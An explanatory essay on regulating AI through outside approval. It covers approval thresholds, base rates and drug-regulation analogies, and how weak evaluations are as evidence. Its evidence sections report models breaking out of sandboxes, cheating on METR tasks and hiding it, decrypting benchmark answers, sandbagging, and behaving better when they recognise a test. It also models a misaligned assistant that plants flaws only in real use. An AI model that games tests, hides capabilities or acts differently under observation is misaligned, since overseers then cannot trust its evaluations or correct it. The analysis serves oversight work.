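# Outside approval of AI deployments and training runs when tests are imperfect and developers adapt

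## What the overseer decides, and when approval is the right decision

Outside approval is a form of regulation in which a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may not release a model, or in some schemes even train one, until a body outside the company agrees. That body, the overseer, can be a national regulator, an international agency or an evaluator that a government has given the power to refuse approval. The developer submits a proposal to deploy a finished model or to start a training run, the long computation that produces one. The overseer bases its decision on the evaluation signal, which is all its evidence about the proposal's safety, including test results, documents, inspections and incident records. Much of that evidence comes from the developer, all of it is incomplete, and developers learn what gets approved.

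Governments have run approval systems for medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades, and plans for AI borrow from them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), for instance, uses three US agencies as models: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. Under their definition, the regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as putting a product on the market, and then uses the test data to decide whether to allow the step in whole or in part, or to veto it.

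Many rules contain only one of the two parts. Under a notification rule, the developer tells an authority what it is about to do and then does it. Disclosure rules work similarly. Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, required developers of certain models to report safety test results to the US government, but they could release the models without waiting for an answer. Audits produce findings, and regulators impose fines after the act. Carpenter and Ezell also distinguish approval from other entry rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be assessed for conformity with standards before they go into use.

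Drug law shows what the veto adds. The US Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect medicines on the market and remove them, but not block them before sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid strep medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze. Its laboratory had checked the medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approval regulation of AI, recounts that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the stock, and that more than 100 people died. A 1938 law passed in response made firms submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug, though it gave the agency only 60 days to object. Amendments in 1962 extended this to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness.

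The two parts also strengthen each other. A regulator can insist on a particular way of testing because the firm needs the results to win approval. Firms also test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence before a launch than they would. And a drug company earns most from its newest products, so it has reason to behave well toward an agency that will review its future drugs. That incentive plausibly carries over to AI developers, who depend on income from successive models, but it is weaker for a developer that thinks the next model will decide the competition. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost to firms comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision.

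Schemes differ in what needs permission. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* considers requiring approval at three points: training, release of the model's weights, and access through the developer's own servers. Weights are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and anyone who holds them can run the model. A developer can switch off its servers after a mistake but cannot recall published weights, so an overseer with doubts about a model may be right to approve access through the servers and refuse release of the weights.

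### The order of moves

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, reduce drug approval to five moves, and with small changes they fit AI:

1. The overseer announces an approval standard, the strength of evidence it will require.
2. The developer decides whether to submit at all. If it does, it prepares the proposal and pays for the tests.
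3. The tests produce evidence, with some error.
4. The overseer approves, rejects or asks for more.
5. After an approval the developer collects its revenue, and the public gets the benefit or the harm.

In the drug model, the regulator cannot ask for more evidence in the fourth move, and the fifth move includes no harm. The company receives the same reward for an ineffective drug as for an effective one, provided the regulator approves it. Bates and colleagues treat this as a simplification, since companies that sell bad drugs also face lawsuits, pressure from insurers and damage to their reputations. For AI, it may be close to the truth in the cases that matter most. *Certified Safe* points out that the harm from a large-scale failure would fall on whole populations, while the rewards of success go largely to users and developers. A developer weighing only its own gains and losses would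 therefore go ahead on weaker evidence than the public should accept, even if it reported every result honestly.

The overseer sets its standard before developers act, so they can plan around it, and the standard also affects who applies. But an overseer may not publish its standard. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) describes a US framework that the administration has not released, so it is unclear which models the framework covers.

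An AI overseer would probably respond most often by asking the developer to do more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists what a regulator could demand when tests fail to show acceptable safety: further tests, more safeguards around the deployed model, or more training on different data. Further tests add evidence about the same proposal, but more training produces a different model. The earlier results apply only partly to that model, so the overseer has to decide how much weight to give them.

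*Certified Safe* orders the steps differently, following the FAA's procedure for new types of aircraft. A developer that plans to train a model above some compute threshold first obtains a training authorisation, for which it submits the model's details, a timeline, estimates of how capabilities will progress and its security measures. During the monitored training run, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. After training, the model goes through the experiments and is checked against the list. If it meets the requirements, a document sets the conditions of deployment. This procedure suits a product whose abilities nobody can fully specify in advance, but the developer designs much of its own examination and learns part of the standard only after spending most of the money.

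### When to approve

The overseer can go wrong in two ways. A false approval lets an unacceptably dangerous proposal go ahead, and a false rejection blocks one that was acceptable. Suppose a false approval costs L and a correct approval gains B, both measured against rejecting the proposal. Let p be the probability that the proposal is acceptable, given everything the overseer has seen. Approving then gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)L, so the overseer should approve only when

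p > L / (L + B).

If L and B are equal, the bar is 50%. If L is nine times B, it is 90%, and if L is fifty times B, it is 50/51, or about 98%. False rejection needs no separate term because its harm is the forgone B.

Medicine has used this rule since the 1970s. In the version that Pauker and Kassirer introduced, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who does not. The two formulas are the same if L replaces H. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives the formula and shows where people misapply it. The formula assumes that no further diagnostic information is available, so it does not cover all the options of an overseer that can still order a test. It also fails when the definition of the disease already includes the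 outcomes that the treatment should prevent, because the calculation then counts those outcomes twice.

An AI overseer could easily make the second mistake. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster whose harm is 5,000 times B. The expected harm from approving it, L, is then 50 times B. L already includes the small chance of disaster, so p must remain the probability that the model is acceptable. An overseer that also adds to p the 99% chance that a dangerous model causes no disaster discounts the danger twice. It would raise p from 95% to 99.95%, and the proposal would wrongly clear the bar for approval.

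Djulbegovic and colleagues also report that doctors have not used the model widely, because its thresholds often look implausible compared with those seen in practice. One of their remedies is an explicit weight for how much the decision-maker minds harm compared with benefit. In the AI case, a weight of two on harm would double L and raise the threshold for approval from 98% to 99%. People can reasonably disagree about this weight, and it is better to debate it openly than to leave it implicit in a judgment that a model is "safe enough".

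### A worked example

In an example with 100 proposals, 80 are acceptable, so the base rate, the share of acceptable proposals before testing, is 80%. Of the acceptable proposals, 95% pass the available test, as do 20% of the unacceptable ones. L is fifty times B, so the bar for approval is 98%.

| Proposals | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Share acceptable | Net value of approving them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
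| All submitted | 80 | 20 | 80% | −920 B |
| Passed one test | 76 | 4 | 95% | −124 B |
| Passed a second, independent test | 72.2 | 0.8 | 98.9% | +32.2 B |
| Passed a second test with shared errors | 72.2 | 3.2 | 95.8% | −87.8 B |

The overseer should reject a proposal that passes the first test, even though it is 95% likely to be acceptable, because the four dangerous proposals in the group would do 200 B of harm and the rest would bring only 76 B of benefit. If the overseer can order a second test whose errors are independent of the first's, only a fifth of the four dangerous proposals pass it. A proposal that passes both tests is 98.9% likely to be acceptable, and the overseer should approve it. The second test also blocks 3.8 acceptable proposals, in addition to the four that failed the first. That loss is real but small here, since the second test turns a group that the overseer would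 have had to reject into one worth 32.2 B, before the cost of testing.

The last row differs in only one assumption, that 80% of the unacceptable proposals that passed the first test also pass the second, perhaps because both tests miss the same thing. The probability that a proposal is acceptable after two passes is then 95.8%, hardly higher than after one. To meet the threshold for approval, the second test would have to stop about 64% of the unacceptable proposals that passed the first.

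So an overseer shouldn't judge a model by how many tests it passes. The FDA's usual practice, as Bates and colleagues describe it, is to ask for two positive trials, or one large trial with a stricter result. An ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a single trial at the conventional level, and one chance in 1,600 of passing two if the trials are independent. That assumption is fairly reasonable when each trial enrols new patients, because much of the error in a drug trial comes from who happened to enrol. In an AI test, the worry is that the test may miss the dangerous behaviour entirely, or that the model may behave well because it is being tested, and running more of the same questions fixes neither problem. Carpenter and Ezell suggest combining unlike methods: attacks by testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, study of the model's internal workings, and trials in realistic settings.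 Different methods can still share a blind spot, but they are more likely than repeats of one test to fail on different models.

### The same pass at different base rates

A pass in the example is 4.75 times as likely from an acceptable proposal as from an unacceptable one (95% divided by 20%). The test contributes only this ratio, which the overseer multiplies by the odds it started with. At a base rate of 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, and a pass raises them to 19 to 1, or a 95% chance that the proposal is acceptable. If only half of the submitted proposals are acceptable, a pass gives 82.6%, and even two independent passes give 95.8%, which is still below the bar for approval. If 95 in 100 are acceptable, a single pass gives 98.9% and the overseer should approve. A single pass is enough for approval once the base rate reaches about 91%.

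Two overseers with the same test, the same result and the same view of the stakes can therefore be right to decide differently if one receives a higher share of bad proposals. To interpret a pass, an overseer needs some estimate of the base rate as well as the test report. Advanced AI has no long record of past proposals with known outcomes to base that estimate on, so an honest overseer would use a range. In the example, approval is right for some base rates between 80% and 95% and wrong for others.

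### What different stakes do to the bar

Drug regulation is the best worked example of how far the right standard moves with L and B. Trials are conventionally designed so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. (This is not the share of approved drugs that are ineffective. In the example above, the corresponding figures are 20% and 5%.) Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked what that chance would be if the regulator set it by its consequences. They used US data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one. They then assigned prior probabilities to the drug being effective or ineffective, and searched for the trial size and cut-off with the lowest expected harm. They counted harm to current and future patients, including volunteers who receive an ineffective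 treatment during the trial.

The best figure for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, about eleven times the convention. It was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver, 8.1% for hypertensive heart disease and 1.2% for prostate cancer, for which the usual standard was too lax. The journal version (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. These numbers depend on how heavily one weighs a death or a side effect, so the exact values matter less than the spread. The same method gives answers that differ by a factor of about twenty because the stakes differ. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, argues more generally that the customary error rates are arbitrary and ignore both the relative harms of the two errors and what the sponsor already believed about the drug.

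Montazerhodjat and Lo also work backwards from an existing standard to the losses that would justify it. The same method works for an AI overseer. One that approves proposals it considers 95% likely to be acceptable is acting as if a false approval does no more than nineteen times as much harm as a correct approval does good, even if it has never stated a figure. For drugs, Bates and colleagues judge that society usually loses more from rejecting an effective drug than from approving an ineffective one, and they accept up to a quarter of approvals being wrong. By contrast, at a bar of about 98%, the overseer may accept at most one chance in 51 of being wrong on any approval.

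AI developers currently make this choice themselves, whereas in aviation the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and manufacturers have to meet it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that leading AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger some response. Some companies respond by stopping, others by adding safeguards, after which release can proceed. Many leave out the safety margin that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for, an allowance for tests that understate a model's abilities and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues also doubt that anyone knows how to combine unlike risks, such as help with biological weapons and the erosion of public trust, into one verdict on a model. The formula skips this problem by treating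 the loss, L, as a single number. An overseer that cannot add the risks up could apply the rule to each severe risk separately and reject the model if any one fails. That is cruder and errs towards false approval, because expected losses add up. Suppose a model has two separate risks, each with a 1.5% chance of being unacceptable and an L of fifty times B. Each meets the 98% threshold alone, but their combined expected loss is 1.5 B, against a gain of at most B.

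### The conditions that drug approval relies on

All of this requires numbers, and Carpenter and Ezell's main contribution is to ask what lets drug regulators supply them. They list six conditions: an identifiable product, identifiable firms, tests that can measure the risks, testing the regulator can observe, development the regulator can observe, and an industry whose structure and surrounding institutions support the other five conditions.

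A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients. An AI model, however, can change after the overseer approves it. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) may alter its risks, and so may the software that other companies build around it to give it tools or let it act in several steps. Carpenter and Ezell think the regulated unit is hard to define, and note that critics call the legal definitions so far both too broad and too narrow.

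The firms that train the underlying models are easier to identify. When Carpenter and Ezell wrote, these developers were generally well known, and the cost of training favoured a small number of them. But the company that deploys a model often didn't train it, and may lack the expertise or inside information to test it properly. Where the weights are public, an overseer may struggle even to identify the deployers.

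Carpenter and Ezell find that approval regulation fits AI worst when it comes to measuring risks. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, have standard ways to measure it and can estimate its probability. With AI, not all the possible harms are known, and many of the known ones can't be given a defensible probability. Trying to provoke bad behaviour helps, but it resembles the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. In the worked example, the 95% and the 20% come from measuring the risks. Without those figures, the overseer can't tell how much evidence of safety a pass provides.

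Observing the tests is hard even with drugs. Companies committed to 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. Banking, the other intensively supervised field, had more than 60,000 government examiners in the United States in 2022. AI developers document their models unevenly, have reasons to withhold information and may not record some internal tests.

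Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power in large data centres, which their operators or a regulator could measure, so development is fairly visible. Training methods that need less computing power, small laboratories and countries with weaker rules all make it harder to observe. Hardly anyone would steal a failed drug compound, but someone who steals a trained model's weights can put them to unsafe use even if the developer never released the model. Carpenter and Ezell take this as a reason to consider approval before training as well as before deployment. On the last condition, a few large firms would be easier to oversee, but AI has no settled equivalent yet of the doctors, pharmacists, insurers and courts that police the use of medicines.

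Carpenter and Ezell say the two greatest obstacles are enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They are explicit that these don't make approval regulation impossible, since drug approval itself took most of a century to develop. *Certified Safe* is more hopeful. It argues that the pool of models to regulate is small, that companies develop them in a standard sequence with natural points at which to require approval, and that approval would narrow the gap between what firms know and what the public knows. But two of the five challenges it lists are specifying a complete set of requirements and finding reliable experiments to test each one, and its most urgent recommendations include better evaluation techniques. So it concedes the harder part of the objection, that good tests are lacking. Requiring approval can make companies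 run tests and hand over the results, but it can't by itself make the tests informative. At a bar of 98%, an uninformative test leaves the overseer rejecting almost everything or approving on trust. Carpenter and Ezell would have regulators learn from lighter rules first, but they warn that the most severe harms could arrive before regulators have learned enough, and could be hard to reverse.

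## What the evidence about a model can and cannot show

For today's tests, no AI overseer has measured pass rates like the 95% and 20% in the worked example. Overseers mostly have the developer's own documents, especially the system card, a report in which the developer describes its tests of a new model and its conclusions about risk.

There are five kinds of evidence about a finished model. None measures safety directly, so the overseer needs an assumption to infer how safe the model is from what the testers saw.

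| Evidence | What people measure | What the overseer infers | Assumption that carries the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Success at tasks that stand in for dangerous ones | Whether the model can do the dangerous thing | A model able to do the dangerous thing would succeed at the tasks, and the testers got the most out of it |
| Tests of behaviour and aims | How often the model misbehaves in staged situations | How often it will misbehave in use | The model behaves the same way in tests and in use |
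| Attacks on safeguards | Whether testers get past the safeguards, and with how much effort | Whether real attackers will | The testers are at least as skilled, persistent and well equipped as the attackers |
| Safety case | Nothing new; it joins the other evidence into an argument | The system is acceptably safe in a stated use | Every step holds, and the argument omits no route to harm |
| Incident records | Harmful events that somebody noticed and reported | How often such events will happen | People notice and report most of them, and future use resembles past use |

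### From results to judgements

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a capability test works. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxies for the dangerous tasks, and try to get the model to complete those proxies. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or adds protection. If it fails, the developer assumes it lacks the dangerous ability.

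Anthropic's biology trials of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, show that measurements of a model can be only loosely connected to the conclusion drawn from them. Experts worked through research scenarios with the model's help, and graders scored their reports. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model stays below its CB-2 threshold, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Neither measure corresponds directly to that threshold. The conclusion seems right to thezvi, who still asks what higher number would have reversed it.

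Anthropic tested the behaviour of Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios, using a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large gain in safety if the model would show the same restraint outside a test.

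Results from attacks on safeguards depend on how hard the testers tried. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Testers can gain an advantage over attackers if the developer lets them use versions without safety training or retrain the model, but they lose it if somebody steals the weights. The results also go out of date quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that after it saw its two newest models become less resistant to jailbreaks, it changed which high-risk requests they refuse.

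A safety case combines evidence into a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The developer would train the agent through debates in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges. The argument rests on four claims: the agent has become good at this debate, agents that are good at it are mostly honest, the agent stays about as honest once deployed, and the remaining errors are tolerable in that setting.

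All four have to be true. If each independently had a 95% chance of being true, the whole argument would have an 81% chance of holding. To reach the 98% bar from the worked example, each would need about 99.5%. Separate arguments for the same conclusion raise the probability that it is true, and Buhl and colleagues suggest that several flawed ones together might make a decent case. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong case from their sketch, partly because it lacks evidence that the model did not hold back during training by avoiding strategies that would have earned it a high reward.

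Incident records describe what models actually did, and they can outweigh reassuring tests. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. But the number of recorded incidents also depends on how hard people looked. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates leading models, found that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and shared such incidents, since it would presumably catch worse ones. It also said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. An overseer therefore can't tell whether a falling count is good news without knowing how the models were monitored.

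### What a clean record excludes

Some error comes from chance alone. In the sandbox test, Opus 5.5 went outside in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. With 1,800 independent scenarios, chance can shift a rate of that size by about 0.8 percentage points in either direction, so the test can't rank the two models. The gap between 3.1% and 21% is far too large to be due to chance.

Chance matters most when testers see no failures at all. Suppose a model fails at a true rate r. The probability of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record solves

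(1 − r)^n = 0.05,

and for small r the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So 3,000 clean trials exclude, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests and handles ten million a day would fail 10,000 times a day. Excluding rates above one in a million takes about three million clean trials. A single failure among the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

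Even this bound is optimistic, because it assumes that the trials are independent. Running each of 30 scenarios 100 times makes 3,000 trials, but if the scenario mostly determines the outcome, the overseer learns little more than it would from 30 trials, and the bound is closer to 10%. The bound also applies only to situations like those the testers sampled. A model may fail mainly in situations that the testers never thought of, and attackers look for those situations.

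When a single failure could be catastrophic, no practical number of trials can give an overseer high confidence that such failures are rare enough. The overseer needs some other reason to think they are rare, or a reason to think that a single one could not do much harm.

### When the testers do not get the most out of a model

Running more trials makes a test result more precise, but it doesn't correct for a test that brings out too little of what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding (the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work), and the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with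 several attempts.

Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, often starts with removing its refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes using a variant with reduced safety training to measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. OpenAI gave METR what it called a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are not the only obstacle. In the biology trials of Mythos 5.2, teams reported significant operational problems that came partly from the product and its tools rather than the model. A better-equipped team might have scored higher, but the trials can't show by how much.

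### When the score measures something else

A test can also run smoothly, with plenty of trials, and measure the wrong thing. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest recent example. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

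The estimate then depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

If a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model for skill at beating this particular test. Discarding such attempts left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. The intervals cover only the statistical uncertainty within each method, which is why the first interval excludes the other two estimates. An overseer with a 50-hour limit would approve or reject the model based on a scoring rule unrelated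 to the danger.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, and did not believe that the model met OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these judgements on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. They may well be sound, but they use the trend in place of a measurement of this model, and this method would be least reliable for a model that broke the trend.

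Another example comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark of how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A high score obtained that way reflects an impressive ability, but not the one BrowseComp is meant to measure.

### When the model can tell that it is in a test

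Every behavioural result rests on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, threatens that assumption, and the signs of it have grown in the newest models. Anthropic gives reviewers tools for reading a model's internal activity and has them examine transcripts of its automated audits, which a judge then scores. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the November 2026 system card. The readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

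Figures from other system cards aren't directly comparable with these. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, gives about 29% for Claude Mythos Preview in April, but that is the share of transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The part of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra card that thezvi quotes records more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi concludes from Google's safety report on that model that awareness is much higher than before, with evidence in both directions on whether it matters. All these rates may be too low. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

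An overseer needs to know how a model's awareness of being tested affects the result, and cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of this. One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in a situation that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment measures behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It still bears on the sandbox results, where the escape rate fell steeply in the same model that voices suspicion of tests more often than its recent predecessors. The fall could come from better behaviour,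 better recognition of tests or both, and the sandbox figures alone can't show which.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with how the models handled similar situations in records of real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Much seems to have depended on what the model thought was being tested. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs in which they identified the real purpose, compared with 22.8% of those in which they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, where ignoring the warning would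 be right. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, but the result means an overseer can't correct for awareness by lowering every score.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and will release it only if it never plants a security flaw. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to plant flaws once in use. The assistant then passes every test.

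- If a misaligned assistant plants a flaw in a fixed 1% of tasks, test or not, a perfect record brings the chance of misalignment below 1 in 20,000.
- If it can't tell tests from use but chooses its rate of misbehaviour to gain the most, it does best at a rate of about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, so a perfect record leaves a 27% chance of misalignment. Over 10,000 later uses it would plant about ten flaws.
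- If it always recognises a test, it passes every time, and the chance of misalignment stays at 50%.

The same 1,000 clean results support all three conclusions. The 3/n bound applies to the first case, in which the failure rate is a fixed property of the model. Partial awareness can be as bad as full awareness. If real use sometimes contains signs that no test could imitate, a misaligned model can behave well until it sees one, and further tests will never catch it. Kovařík and colleagues offer these cases as deliberately simple models, and nobody has shown that a current AI model plans its behavior across tests and real use in this way. The test results don't settle how likely such planning is, so the overseer has to judge that.

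### Blind audits

One way to find out how much auditors miss is to have one team plant a flaw in a model and other teams look for it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran this kind of blind auditing exercise in their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue whatever the automated scorers used in its training would rate highly, even where users would not want it. Three of four teams uncovered the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers.

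Three of the four teams found the flaw, which is too little evidence to estimate a detection rate precisely. If the four attempts are treated as equal trials, the result is consistent with any true rate between 19% and 99%. The trials weren't equal, however, because the only team with an ordinary outsider's access failed. All four teams also examined the same flawed model, so the exercise can't show how often auditors would wrongly flag a sound one.

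*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a 2025 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a later exercise that included honest models as well as models that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed on tests. One team prepared five models, and another tried to identify the sandbagging ones but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a sandbagging model imitated a weaker one well. Training the models on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

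This second result is more encouraging than it sounds, because an overseer cares more about what a model can do than whether the model hid it. Brief training showed what the model could do, but the tasks were ones where someone could supply a correct demonstration. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise on their own in training, so even a large set of such exercises would establish the miss rate only for planted flaws.

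### Whether tests can support a claim of safety

Barnett and Thiergart argue from problems like these that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Success at a task proves that the model can do it, but failure may mean either that it can't or that the evaluators haven't found how to get the model to do it, and there is no principled way to tell which. The model's performance may improve later, when people add training, tools or better ways of using it. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task may learn what it lacks from material available during the task. Evaluators may also never have considered the relevant danger. Barnett and Thiergart think more thorough testing cannot remove these limits as long as evaluators judge capability from observed behaviour.

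This claim about proof is hard to dispute, but the approval rule requires only a probability, which a model's failure on a test can still change. The failure is weak evidence of inability if the evaluators barely tried to get the model to succeed, and much stronger evidence if they trained it on the task. An overseer could estimate the remaining gap between test scores and actual ability by repeating old tests with newer methods and recording how far the scores rise. The jump from 5% to 71% is one such result, and it supports a wide margin.

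*Declare and Justify*, the companion paper, offers a way to use tests despite their limits. A developer would have to list the assumptions behind its evaluations and justify each one, and outside experts would review the justifications. For a finished model, the main assumptions are that the evaluators considered all the relevant threats, that a model capable of a dangerous task would also succeed at the proxy tasks, and that the evaluators adequately elicited the model's capabilities. Regulators could stop development and certain deployments if the tests revealed danger or the justifications were inadequate. An evaluation without these justifications would still provide information, but the developer could not offer it as an argument for safety.

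How much this helps depends on the risk. To rule out misuse, a developer needs to show only that its evaluators can get more out of the model than attackers could, rather than establish a true upper bound on the model's abilities. It can support that claim by comparing the two groups' skills, tools and access. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state, and they consider current evaluations extremely likely to miss important threats. If a model might cause harm on its own, comparing evaluators with human attackers doesn't help, because the model may use abilities that no evaluator found. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify assuming that evaluators have elicited all of such a model's abilities.

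Applied strictly, their rule would stop a developer who relies on such a model being incapable of serious harm. The developer would need an argument that works even if the model is capable. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes such an argument. The agent that runs experiments works in a data centre that has no outside connection and is regularly reset by the developer, so a few bad actions can do only limited damage. Engineers can examine a data centre more directly than a model's aims, although the sketch still assumes that the agent is not extremely superhuman. A developer that wants to release a model to the public can't make the same argument.

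## How the approval standard changes which proposals are submitted

The worked example assumed that 80 of every 100 proposals were acceptable. This base rate depends partly on the overseer's approval standard, because developers consider the standard when deciding what to submit. A lenient standard makes it worthwhile to submit models that developers themselves doubt, while a strict one deters developers from submitting some good ones.

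### When a bad proposal is worth submitting

Tetenov (2016), in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing*, introduced a simple model of this choice. A developer pays C to have a proposal tested and earns R if the overseer approves it. Suppose the developer knows that the proposal is unacceptable, and that such a proposal has a chance a of passing anyway. Applying brings in aR on average and costs C, so the developer applies whenever aR is greater than C. To deter it, the overseer needs

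a ≤ C / R.

This condition depends only on the developer's money, not on the harm to the public. If it holds and developers know whether their proposals are acceptable, they submit only acceptable ones.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a $10 million drug trial that passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. A company that knows its drug is ineffective would lose $5 million on average by running the trial if approval is worth $100 million, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, it would gain $40 million on average. If companies then tested twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

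A stricter trial that passes only 0.5% of useless drugs makes it unprofitable again for companies to test drugs they know are useless. If companies kept submitting the same drugs, and the stricter trial still passed 80% of the effective ones, the share of approved drugs that are useless would fall from 56% to 11%. It falls to zero instead, because companies stop submitting the useless drugs.

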